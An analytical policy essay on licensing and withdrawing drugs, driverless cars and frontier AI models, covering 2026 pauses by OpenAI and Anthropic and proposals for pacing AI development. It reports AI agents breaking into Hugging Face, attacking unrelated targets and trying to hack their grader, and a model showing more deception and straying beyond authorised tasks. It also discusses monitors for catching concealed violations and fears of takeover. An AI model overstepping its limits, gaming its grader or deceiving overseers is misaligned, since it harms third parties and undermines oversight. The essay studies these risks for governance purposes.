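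The new powers also help only if the FDA uses them. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed its confirmatory trial in 2024, and an advisory committee voted that the data didn't support full approval. The FDA refused to grant full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA identified further safety concerns and asked the company to withdraw the drug, which the company did.

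#### Yearly renewal in the European Union

An American accelerated approval remains in force until someone ends it. The EU's equivalent, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and report on its outstanding studies. Regulators therefore have to review each conditionally authorised drug every year.

In practice, yearly renewal has rarely ended an authorisation. In the scheme's first ten years, the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations and revoked none. If a company applies for renewal on time, its authorisation stays valid until the European Commission decides, so the yearly deadline makes officials reconsider a drug without making them decide quickly. Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023, the EU's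 scientific committee recommended against renewal. The Commission declined to renew the authorisation in March 2025, after a re-examination and further reviews.

### Why regulators delay withdrawal

People who depend on a product will fight to keep it. In 2025, the FDA told the manufacturer of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to stop shipping it after several patients who had taken it died of acute liver failure. Patients and parents campaigned to restore access, and the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. People who would be better off without a product usually speak up less, partly because they may never find out that it failed them.

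The company has also invested money it can't recover. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, laid off 30% of its staff after the FDA refused approval. An official who withdraws a small company's only product may put the company out of business.

Withdrawal can also look like an admission that the regulator made a mistake. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, another Duchenne drug, although patients in its trials had less than 1% of the normal level of a muscle protein. Key FDA staff had thought that at least 10% was needed for a benefit to be reasonably likely. The drug is still on sale, even though its manufacturer has not supplied the required confirmatory data. Outsiders cannot tell how much embarrassment contributes to such delays, but an agency that overruled its own staff has a reason to keep waiting for favorable data.

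Dependence is a weaker reason to delay withdrawing the renewal agent, because physicians can do the same job. It is a much stronger reason with a general-purpose model that thousands of companies have built into their products, since withdrawing it could disrupt all of them at once. Developers also invest far more in a frontier model than drug companies invest in most drugs. But a withdrawal need not destroy an AI developer's business, because the developer can often restore an older version or correct the new one, while a drug company can't repair a molecule that doesn't work.

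The regulator should also find it easier to admit error if an update caused the problem, because it can truthfully say that it approved a different version. But the developer may offer a quick correction every time, and officials may accept it to avoid an argument. The rule therefore requires new evidence before access resumes.

### How California suspended Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

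Cruise showed a video to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't mention the later movement. The department learned of it from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Eleven days later, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Cruise told Axios that it had shown the department the full video (*California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023). In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with a different agency.

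The department could act this fast because its rules allow immediate suspension when there is an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension. The department set no end date and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the problems. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the company in effect went back a stage.

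The department acted after one crash, without waiting for enough crashes to estimate a rate. The crash had revealed a dangerous behaviour that other Cruise cars might share, and the missing footage made the company's other statements harder to trust. The decision was also easier because passengers could easily find another taxi. The renewal agent's regulator could copy most of this, including the rule that misrepresenting safety information is itself a ground for suspension. But California acted only after somebody was badly hurt, so the case is stronger evidence that a regulator can withdraw approval quickly than that doing so prevents the first injury.

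### Remedies for slow withdrawal

Automatic expiry is most useful when a regulator is unlikely to act on a failed test. To avoid the EU's difficulty with Translarna, the licence should limit how long access can continue while officials consider a renewal.

If a licence expires because officials take three months too long to read a report, patients may lose a good service through a delay they didn't cause. The rule should therefore take account of why the decision is late. When the developer has submitted complete evidence on time, the licence could allow one 90-day extension for current users, with no new users and a public explanation from the regulator. When the developer is late, the licence should expire and physicians should take over the patients. Another extension could also harm patients, because they would remain exposed to a system that nobody has shown to be safe enough. Expiry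 is unsuitable for something users can't replace, such as the only treatment for a fatal disease. In that case, current users could keep access after an individual review while new ones wait.

Requiring the confirmatory test to be under way before approval is probably the best-supported remedy. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug without it. Few patients may agree to be randomly assigned to the agent or a physician for their renewal once the agent is freely available, so the developer should recruit a comparison group first. Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn’t Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports that some companies working on rare diseases object that they would have to spend heavily before anyone accepts their surrogate measure. This objection is weaker for the renewal agent because ordinary use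 supplies most of the test cases, and the developer mainly needs reviewers, working logs and a contract with an evaluator.

A regulator could discourage delay by requiring the developer to deposit a bond and lose part of it for each month that a promised test is late. If the agent earns its developer $200,000 a month and each late month costs $50,000, the developer still gains $150,000 by waiting, so the monthly penalty has to exceed the monthly earnings. The regulator should return the rest of the bond when the developer finishes the test, whatever the result. Otherwise it would punish developers for reporting bad results, which is one objection to proposals that tie drug prices to confirmatory trials. Bonds also burden small companies most, while a very large company may choose to lose the money and delay the test anyway.

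A prepared fallback makes withdrawal less disruptive. In stage 3, the agent might handle 6,000 renewals a week, with physicians reviewing 10% of them. At five minutes a case, that takes 50 hours a week, which two physicians could cover if each reviewed for 30 hours. Restoring full review would take 500 hours, or about 17 physicians. If the developer has only ten on call, the regulator should cap the agent at 3,600 renewals a week. Otherwise, if the agent proved faulty, officials would have to keep it running or leave patients without renewals.

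Separate bodies could grant and review licences, so that reviewers wouldn't have to condemn their own decisions. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles shares authority over driverless cars with the state's utilities commission, an arrangement with benefits that can also be awkward. The commission approved a large expansion of Cruise's service two months before the crash, although San Francisco had asked it to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The department could stop the cars without waiting for the commission to change its mind. However, the department had issued Cruise's permits itself, which shows that an agency can sometimes reverse its own decision quickly.

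A second body can also be late or contradict the first. Almost two years after Makena was withdrawn, Axios (2025) covered a report in which the inspector general of the FDA's parent department raised concerns about three of 24 accelerated approvals, including Makena's. When Medicare demanded more evidence before it would pay freely for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug the FDA had approved, critics asked why an insurer was setting a scientific standard. A small review panel inside the regulator, with its own staff and a deadline, would avoid some of this confusion. The panel should also be accountable for delays, because one that hears only about injuries may become too cautious.

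### Legal limits in the United States

Courts can overturn an American federal agency's decision to refuse or withdraw a licence if the agency fails to give adequate reasons. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency must normally describe the problem in writing and give the holder a chance to correct it. It can act faster if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health or safety requires it.

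The same federal law weakens automatic expiry. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence doesn't expire until the agency decides on the application. For expiry to work as intended in a federal AI scheme, Congress would have to write an exception. States have their own rules.

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, though the hearing can sometimes come afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a horse trainer's licence without a prior hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect few such problems for AI licensing, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. The terms of a progress-based licence could entitle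 a developer that finishes a stage to a reasoned decision, but not to the next stage.

They also think a general licensing scheme for AI models would need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise rules this important. Existing powers can still cover some cases. For example, in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

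Restricting a model's release could also lead to a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms to some extent, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. Text that people create with a model is probably protected. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of these questions.

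If a court treated release as speech, a licence requirement could count as a prior restraint, a rule that people need official permission before they speak. Such a scheme generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify each refusal. The government's duty to justify refusals conflicts with the rule that developers must prove their systems safe. A scheme can avoid these requirements if it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of content.

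The legal standard may therefore depend on the kind of safety test. A test of whether an agent breaks out of its restrictions is mostly about conduct. A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon depends on what the text says, so a court might require a restriction based on that test to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think that preventing such weapons could meet this standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less sure that courts would accept the risk of losing control of AI, which may seem too abstract.

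These issues are unlikely to trouble the renewal agent's regulator much, because sending a prescription to a pharmacy is conduct rather than speech. A regulator of frontier models should be more careful. Written milestones would help it show that its standards are clear, and limited access restricts less speech than a complete ban. But it should also collect enough evidence to justify each refusal on its own, in case a court places the burden of proof on the government.

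## Staged release of frontier models in 2026

No US federal law creates progress-based licences for frontier models, but in 2026 the government and two leading developers held back several models, then let some go ahead. Nobody had written licence terms beforehand, so the conditions for going ahead ranged from fairly clear to unknown.

| Case | Restriction | Condition for lifting it | Who judged | What followed |
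|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June | Forced withdrawal | No published standard | Commerce Department | Available again on July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers only | Approval of each customer | The government | Wider release |
| OpenAI's largest training run, August | On hold | "More evidence of alignment" | OpenAI | Another pause in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No release | OpenAI's own alignment standards | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
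| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining moved from November to January | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Anthropic | Decision due in January 2027 |

### Restrictions by the government

Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected users, but released Fable 5 to the public. An early version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, had alarmed people in cybersecurity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the preview as evidence that frontier models carry real risks for finance, infrastructure and national security, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

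On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls can stop a release quickly, but they don't include a safety test that a model could pass. Both models were available again 19 days later. Because there was no published standard, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had fixed something or officials had changed their minds.

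OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government approved customers one by one. Its decisions were about the customers, and a bank with good security might deserve access even to a model that had failed a safety test. The release resembled the first stage of a licence because it limited who could use the system, but no published rule tied wider release to how the model behaved for its first users.

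Both cases are hard to reconcile with the executive order President Trump had signed on June 2. The order directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It imposes no new mandatory rules on developers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected hours before he was due to sign it in May. The order provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow releases.

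A time limit on reviews is useful to developers, but it doesn't specify what a model has to achieve. The testing framework might, but the government hasn't published it, and developers who haven't seen it can't plan their safety work around it. Conner lists other open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

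The White House Accord of September 29 is public, but it regulates how companies supervise themselves. Business Standard describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are supposed to cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Companies are supposed to correct any problems found. But the Accord doesn't make training or release depend on the auditor's findings, so it has neither stages nor milestones. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

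### Restrictions that companies put on themselves

In early August, while testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI had made this rule before it had a valuable model to hold back, which is how a capability threshold is meant to work.

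OpenAI also had reason for caution because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more isolated computing environments.

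Some of the conditions for resuming are much easier to verify than others. An engineer can check that the environment is isolated by trying to reach the internet from inside it. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment" through smaller training runs and tests, but it set no deadline and no pass mark, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the same results justify starting the run.

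OpenAI was much more precise about when to stop. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. So the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

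OpenAI judged its own progress throughout, though it voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Several people who might have challenged an optimistic judgement had recently left, including the head of safety systems (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September the company announced Astra. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

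OpenAI provided the best example of a company enforcing a standard later that month, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, with problems including more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

This resembles a failed milestone followed by a corrected attempt, except that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that the later model, GPT-6.2, was good enough. The release shows that OpenAI was satisfied. To conclude that the problems were gone, outsiders would also need both models' scores on the same tests, results from some fresh tests, and the number of versions OpenAI tried in between, since the best of many versions may have passed by luck.

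#### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

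The default is right, because the training waits until someone is satisfied. It is less clear what would satisfy Anthropic. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These figures mostly measure effort. Fixing 18,000 problems is much less impressive if 100,000 remain than if 500 do. Anthropic also describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so it could drop them in January without breaking a promise.

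Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is about giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety bars rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios. By that standard, neither OpenAI's two weeks nor Anthropic's six is very informative, because a company could spend six weeks solving a serious problem or finishing unrelated engineering.

### Risks that arise before release

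The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, while the agents were still working for their developer, so a licence that applied only to public release would not have covered it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

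A developer's own staff are often the first heavy users of a frontier model. They give it access to code, computing clusters and internal documents, and may run thousands of copies at once. A member of the public who misuses the model has to get past its safeguards, but a model working on the company's own systems may be able to change those safeguards. It could also influence the training of the next model, which might have the same faults and be better at hiding them.

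Unlike a frontier model, the renewal agent can't do much harm until it has patients. For a frontier model, a regulator would need gates before the largest training runs, before wide internal use, and before the model helps to build its successor, as well as before release. OpenAI's alignment test for Astra was a gate on wide internal use. The public restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 came later, after much of the internal risk had begun.

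This makes a regulator's work harder, because the regulator can count customers and read release announcements but has to rely on evaluators inside the company to find out which model wrote a piece of research code.

### OpenAI's successive limits

Pachocki's proposed limit on capability would hold until developers reached a milestone in monitoring. He writes in a post for OpenAI that he expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and doubts that AI will speed up safety research enough for it to keep pace with pretraining. Developers should therefore agree on how to evaluate the next models, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, before anyone uses them.

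Of the companies' proposals, this one is closest to a progress-based licence. Its main gap is that a company could meet the milestone by announcing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring without showing that it works. A usable version might require the new monitor to catch 95% of planted violations chosen by an outside evaluator, including violations by models trained to hide their reasoning. Whether 95% is enough would depend on how much harm the missed violations could cause.

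In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman turned the idea into a sequence of thresholds limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. Their two principles, as summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, are that the limit should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold should concern whether people can still oversee what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding.

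Tying the limit to human ability is risky because people with better AI tools can do more, so a company could cite the benefits of one model as a reason to permit the next. The essay also doesn't say where to set the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. It calls the limit a decision for society but gives governments no specific role.

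Altman and Brockman identify why voluntary restraint is hard to maintain. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether its rivals were doing the same. A shared standard would help only if someone could verify that developers were following it.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wants legislation to provide the enforcement that OpenAI's proposal lacks. He proposes five principles, which Diario TI and Mynavi News set out in detail:

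1. Developers assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
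4. A much more capable model may not help to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can block models above certain capability thresholds if safety hasn't improved to match.

Under the fifth principle, a developer earns permission for more capability by improving safety, which is the basic idea of licensing on progress. But Amodei leaves the threshold values to an agency and doesn't specify how much safety is enough at each level. The agency could set the first thresholds so high that they had no effect for years, or so low that every new model needed a special decision.

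thezvi supports several of the principles but doubts that they have enough teeth. A company that wants to game a risk report probably can. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another for its own use. The promise of employee-like access has also proved hard to keep, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

#### What the waiting period would do

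The waiting period is the most specific part of Amodei's plan. He compares it to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running too fast. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version that starts when training ends, which is much shorter than the period he wants the law to require.

Suppose a company needs 120 days of research to build its next model if it uses only its current one. A newly trained model would do the same research two or ten times as fast. While the company waits to use the new model, it continues the research with the current one, then finishes it with the new one.

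| Wait | Days to build the next model, if the new one doubles research speed | Days, if it multiplies research speed by ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| 14 days | 67 | 25 |
| 60 days | 90 | 66 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

If AI doubles the speed of research, the 90-day calculation is 90 + (120 − 90) / 2 = 105, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the next model by only a week. The rule therefore causes little delay if fears of runaway progress turn out to be exaggerated, but it has a much larger effect if AI speeds up research tenfold, when people would most need the time.

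Unless the agency intervened, a company could use a poorly understood model to help develop its successor after 90 days, so the wait still isn't a safety criterion. The law would also have to define safety work, and it would have to define "much more capable" so that a company couldn't release a series of small improvements that each fell below the limit.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

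More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists tentative proposals for what the United States could do alone, ordered roughly from easiest to most difficult.

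The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. A pause is quick to set up, but it includes no test for allowing development to resume, so the group treats it as a stopgap.

A second option is to let development continue with less computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving its models. To stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work, the government would require them to publish the results and most of the code. A company could still use the safety share to make its models more capable, but it would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the findings for free. However,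 researchers may avoid working on a company's newest methods if they would have to reveal them. The group suggests starting at 5% while regulators learn how much secrecy to allow.

Alternatively, a rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time after they finished training it, perhaps nine months. In the example with 120 days of research, the old model would do all of the work, so the next model would take at least 120 days however good the new one was. Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the limits on computing power, not both.

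Its preferred final option is a cap on assessed risk. Several outside assessors would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

If three companies each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the 1% limit is enormously high, and contrasts it with the FAA's ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It assumed that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk. A regulator that adopted the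 limit as a final criterion would be accepting a level of risk that almost nobody would accept from an airline.

A risk cap has advantages over the simpler options. It would let a company continue if it had a good safety case, and reward it for choosing a safer but less efficient design. If a company caught a model trying to corrupt its successor, the obvious response would be to withdraw that model, which a limit on computing power wouldn't require. But nobody knows how to estimate these risks reliably. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* contains no numerical risk estimates, and two assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. The proposal leaves open who would choose the assessors and how much weight each would get.

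### Objections to licensing frontier models

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. An official could delay a company for political reasons and claim the reason was safety. The AI Futures Project accepts that a risk cap is especially open to such abuse because it depends on judgement. A fixed limit on computing power treats companies alike and makes favouritism easier to detect.

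But the government already has some of this power. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without a new licensing law. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, which would make arbitrary decisions harder. So the objection does little to justify the present system, though it is a good reason to prefer simple rules until regulators have earned more trust.

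Le Pogam also thinks large companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei's proposals exempt small developers. The Decoder reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects startups, but not necessarily a fast-growing challenger that passes those thresholds. Large companies could also get their own testing methods written into the rules. Lehane, who works for one of those companies, argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because frontier developers now largely set their own. The regulator can limit capture by accepting different technical methods and having people with no stake in the companies write the tests.

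#### Foreign competition

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Without cooperation, any American restriction gives Chinese developers some time to catch up. American competitors may not slow down either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was preparing to wait.

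The share of the American lead lost to a restriction depends on how large the lead is and how often the restriction applies. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In the example where a new model doubles research speed, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation. Over four generations, the delay would add up to about six months, which might be the whole lead.

This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would progress as fast if American ones slowed down. The AI Futures Project thinks they wouldn't, because they learn from the outputs of American models and use American research. It estimates the current American lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Poor security also makes racing less useful, since a rival could steal a powerful model soon after an American company finished it. A delay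 spent on better security might even increase the effective lead. These estimates come from a group that favours slowing down, and they support delays of months much better than delays of years.

#### The gap between internal and public models

If a regulator delays release but allows internal use, the models available to the public fall further behind those that companies use themselves. A developer might use a model for six months before anyone outside can study it or prepare for its effects. The developer's staff would have an advantage over everyone else, and by the time of release the model might already have helped to build a stronger one. This is a serious objection to licensing only release, and it applies to the government's restrictions in 2026.

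The waiting rules for AI research could reverse the usual order of access, giving the public a new model before the company's own researchers can use it. If a company can't use the model for that research until nine months after training, it has a reason to sell access in the meantime. That would help society prepare, but it would also create pressure to release the model early, so release would still need its own safety test.

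#### A ban on superintelligence

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. A ban makes most sense if no test could show that people would remain in control of such a system, or if there might be no way to recover from the first failure. Models that recognise when they are being tested are hard to test, which gives some support to the case for a ban. Staged approval may also make the final step harder to refuse, because investment and expectations build up along the way.

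Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, values the benefits, and believes that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. Altman and Brockman partly support a ban, since they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

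A ban would need many of the same tools as a licence. Regulators would have to define superintelligence, measure how close each developer was to it, and inspect companies for secret projects. A progress-based licence could have the same result as a ban if nobody ever met the conditions for crossing the last threshold. But under a licence, companies would work right up to that threshold, and if regulators had set it too high, they might find out only after a developer had passed the point where systems become dangerous. A ban could set its limit much earlier, but it would also rule out systems that might have been safe and useful.
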